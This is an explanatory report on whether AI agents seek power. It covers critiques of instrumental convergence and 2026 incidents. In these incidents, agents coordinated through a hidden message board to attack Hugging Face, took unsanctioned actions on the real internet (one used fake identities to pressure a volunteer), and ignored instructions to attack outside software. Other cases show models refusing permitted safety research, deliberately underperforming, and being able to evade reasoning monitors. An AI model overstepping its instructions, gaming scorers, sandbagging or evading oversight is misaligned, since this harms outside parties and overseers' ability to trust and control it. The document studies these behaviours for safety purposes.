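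An agent also won't necessarily do what would help it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that many statements of the thesis, including Bostrom's, move from the claim that power would help with most goals to the claim that agents will pursue it. A stolen million pounds would help most people with most of their plans, but few rob banks, because robbery would damage their other goals. An AI agent could also have several goals, or a goal that includes staying within its instructions.

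Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about how far an agent will go in seeking power. A state that seeks power won't necessarily destroy its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in them. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If raising the chance of success by one in a million counts, almost everything promotes almost every goal, and an agent would still need a reason to pursue so small a gain.

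The critics disagree about whether a rational agent would protect its goals. Gallow finds a bias toward protecting them, while Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality about means doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. Their conclusion matters for safety because an agent that doesn't protect its goals is easier to correct. But a trained model could resist changes to its goals even if rationality doesn't require it to.

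Given these objections, the theorem doesn't justify a confident forecast that trained agents will seek power. Trained agents could still be unsafe, since a developer could produce a power-seeking agent by rewarding the wrong behaviour. Researchers have to observe trained agents to find out whether they seek power.

### What agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. Some tasks were impossible because the required flaw does not work on an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the test's targets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an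 attack on Hugging Face. Many carried on after writing in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task.

Those 700 were about 58 per cent of the agents that had found the message board. If the "tens of thousands" of agents that OpenAI launched numbered at least 20,000, no more than about 3.5 per cent of them took part. The agents read each other's messages, so their decisions were not independent. The low overall share may reflect a lack of opportunity more than good conduct. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in.

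About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell. The rest were copies of a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its cyber classifiers, which are filters that block attacks.

Later that month, something similar happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm.

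Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one long sequence by a single agent. Later agents reused accounts it had left behind, so even the 10 runs were not fully independent.

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. OpenAI says the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution. But impossible tasks can't fully explain this behavior, because some agents did the same when they had everything they needed. AISI also concedes, in a passage Willison quotes from its technical report, that it is uncertain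 how far the agents distinguished real people from parts of the exercise.

AISI then built a simulation to test for this kind of attack before GPT-6 Astra's release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on simulated outside software in 29.2 per cent of runs. The figure was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. When AISI rewrote the instructions to forbid attacks on anything outside a short list of targets, Astra still occasionally carried out such attacks.

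Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. The automatic reply was to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automatic. The test left room for misunderstanding, since a human contractor who got that reply might also go ahead with something doubtful, though probably not with an attack on a stranger's software.

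AISI had again switched off the classifiers, and Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The classifiers could have stopped some of the attacks, which is a good reason not to apply the 29.2 per cent figure to the public product. But their absence doesn't explain why the model started an attack. Impossible tasks, vague instructions and open internet access explain that better, and ordinary customers can easily create all three by accident.

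OpenAI's own tests, described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), were more favourable. In simulations of ordinary work, Astra received about half as many serious warnings as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 for Astra across 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, and 73 for Sol. The two sets of results needn't conflict, because a model could behave better than its predecessor in routine office work and worse in a difficult hacking exercise. For a company deciding whether to use Astra, the more useful test is the one that most resembles its own work. Even at the rate in OpenAI's tests, a firm that runs a million tasks would see roughly 600 serious warnings.

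Tests of capability are often confused with these results. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. AISI had assigned the attack, so the result measures what the models can do on request. That ability increases the harm an agent could cause if it went beyond its instructions, but the result is not evidence of how often an agent would do so.

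### Abilities that agents left unused

In 112 of AISI's 122 runs (92 per cent), the agent took none of the unsanctioned actions that AISI was looking for. This is strong evidence against the idea that agents use every ability they have. It is weaker evidence of restraint, because an agent that solves its task by the intended route does not need fake identities, and a less capable model may be unable to carry out the deception.

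A few agents in the Hugging Face incident came closer to restraint. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out. Another wanted to email a researcher from an account the agents had broken into, but it asked the others first and dropped the idea when one objected that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into helping). Wijk and colleagues found that such objections rarely changed what the agents did. The agents that decided against the email were also using stolen access, so their sense of what was off limits was inconsistent at best.

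Refusals are clearer cases, because the operator asks the model to use an ability and the model declines. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed cases of sabotage. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to do safety-related research, citing concerns about taking part in their own training, among other reasons. Such refusals limit what AI does, but those limits are not always desirable.

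Models have also underperformed on purpose. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in December 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, normally got nearly all of a set of multiplication problems right. It got only about a third right after reading documents which implied that a high score would lead to the removal of its arithmetic ability. This is evidence against full use, because the model left an ability unused. But it apparently did so to keep the ability, which is the sort of behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. A low score may therefore mean that a model lacks the skill, that the developer used a poor method of elicitation or that the model is holding back.

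The ability to escape monitoring may be another that models mostly don't use. Developers check for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models like Astra could evade this kind of monitoring, but the finding comes largely from tests that instructed them to try. Finding out whether a model would do so unprompted requires a separate test, which is hard to run if the model can tell it is being tested.

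### Three explanations

Researchers have three main explanations for the unsanctioned actions. Each predicts them in different situations, and more than one could be true. Agents may be pursuing the score that decides whether they pass. Training may have rewarded persistence so consistently that agents keep going where a person would stop. Or agents may have a drive for power that goes beyond any particular task.

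| Explanation | Where unsanctioned actions should appear | What should reduce them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pursuit of the assigned score | Hard or impossible tasks, with actions aimed at whatever decides the score | Solvable tasks, and scoring that agents cannot influence |
| Training that rewards persistence | Many kinds of task, even without a score, at rates that vary with how developers trained the model | Training that rewards stopping, asking or admitting failure |
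| A general drive for power | Wherever access or resources are available, including after the task is finished | Mainly fewer opportunities, unless training removes the drive |

The agents attacked Hugging Face mostly for the sake of their score. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period, and 97 showed an interest in learning about the scorer or getting access to it. The agents had already worked out the answers to their tasks illegitimately, but they assumed the scorer would check how they got them. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone. One of the main coordinating agents apparently lost interest in Hugging Face after other agents found no connection between the company's systems and the test.

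Other evidence supports this. AISI concluded that its agents acted to complete the task they had been set. Every model that AISI checked for cheating on its cyber tests also attempted to cheat. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior", after the spirits in stories who grant a wish in a way the wisher never intended.

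But some of these agents gave up their own scores to help others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. They volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail, so that the rest could learn how the scoring worked. Many had already concluded that their own chances were poor, so they were giving up little. At least one still had a very large budget for further attempts and agreed after others pressed it.

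Training could explain this. OpenAI called the main model a "highly persistent" internal model, and a researcher told Wijk and colleagues that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain situations. Agents had also been using improvised message boards during training since May. If the boards helped them earn reward, training would have strengthened the habit. The difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's runs also fits this explanation, though Mythos may simply have been better at finding ways out of the exercise.

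Direct evidence is missing because OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave the effects of training out of the investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what METR would want to know, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs had strengthened this behaviour. A developer could test this by giving the same tasks to copies of a model saved at different stages of training.

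Some of the evidence looks like a drive for power. Of the 100 agents classified, 66 showed a broader interest in gaining shared infrastructure or credentials, beyond what they immediately needed. Instrumental convergence predicts this even for an agent whose only goal is a good score, since access to more computers might always help. So the incident supports a modest version of Bostrom's claim, in which agents gather resources that look useful for their current task.

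The evidence gives much less support to the idea that the agents had a drive separate from their task. Agents volunteered for experiments that could permanently end their runs, which they would not have done if they valued their own survival. They put a lot of effort into deceiving the automatic scorer but rarely wrote about hiding from people. In AISI's runs, no agent tried to break out of its sandbox, the sealed environment that protected AISI's other systems.

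An agent that sought power and understood its situation would also behave well whenever it expected to be watched, so good behaviour in tests can't rule this explanation out. The investigators also couldn't read everything themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They said they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

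An experiment could distinguish between the explanations better than another incident would. Researchers could give agents a task they can solve, let them confirm that they have passed, and leave unrelated passwords within reach while they still have time to act. Agents that pursue only the score should ignore the passwords. If persistence is the cause, models with different training should behave differently, and those that carry on should mostly keep working on the finished task. If many kinds of agents collect the passwords and keep them with no task left to do, that would greatly strengthen the case for a general drive for power.
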